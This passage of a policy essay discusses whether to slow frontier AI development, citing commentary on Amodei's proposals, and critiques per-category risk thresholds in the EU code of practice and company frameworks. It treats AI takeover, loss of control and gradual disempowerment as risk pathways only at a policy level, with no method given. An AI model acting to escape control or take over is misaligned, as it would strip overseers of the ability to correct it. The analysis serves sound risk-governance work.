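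A slowdown's effect on other pathways depends on who takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) doubts that the proposed measures address the danger and cites Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. His November plan for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

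Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics also worry a slowdown would entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, so a slowdown run by a public authority would address much of that objection. Vermeer rejects the stronger proposal to shut down AI development, arguing that it makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits.

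The three-pathway example shows how much the side effect matters. Suppose a slowdown cuts the risks from takeover and misuse by 30% but raises the risk from concentration of power by 20%. Both original experts would find that it removes 22.5 points, still slightly more than the average for A or B. But an expert who gives concentration of power 70% of the risk, and the other two pathways 15% each, would find that it adds 5 points. Two experts who disagree sharply can therefore both support a measure that a third has good reason to consider harmful. A government could make the slowdown acceptable to more people by also limiting how the leading companies may use their advantage.

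### Rules that divide risks into categories

Current rules mostly deal with one kind of risk at a time. The European Union's 2025 code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks. Company frameworks use similar lists. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself, and sets capability levels for each category that require stronger safeguards.

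Nobody has to rank the pathways, because each category of risk has its own threshold. A biologist can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen without first deciding how likely a takeover is, and a company knows which result requires it to act.

But a threshold for each category doesn't limit the total. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe in any category. A model with a 0.9% chance in each of four categories would pass, with a total risk of up to 3.6%, while a model with a 1.1% chance in one category and none in the others would fail. A company could make the second model pass by reducing that one risk slightly, but under these rules it would have no reason to adopt a single measure that cut all four of the first model's risks by a third.

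In practice the thresholds are seldom probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that published risk estimates mostly measure what an AI model can do, which is an input to a risk model and not its result. A high score on a hacking test is weak evidence of how many criminals would use the AI model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. Published scenarios tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and seldom describe every step from hazard to harm.

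Some pathways fit none of the usual categories. A company that lawfully replaced its workforce with AI, or a government that used an obedient AI to stay in power, could contribute to gradual disempowerment without crossing a threshold for weapons or hacking. The EU's AI Act, on which the code rests, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of what could make a war worse. Racing between developers is also hard to limit by testing one company's model, because it depends on what the other companies do.

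The rules are less fragmented than their lists suggest, because the EU code also requires security and often outside evaluation, which both protect against several of its named risks. Touzet and colleagues describe a more integrated system, in which developers would model whole scenarios and the links between them, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Their system would need better estimates than anyone can make today. In the meantime, regulators could ask companies to state which other risks each major safeguard lowers and which it might raise.
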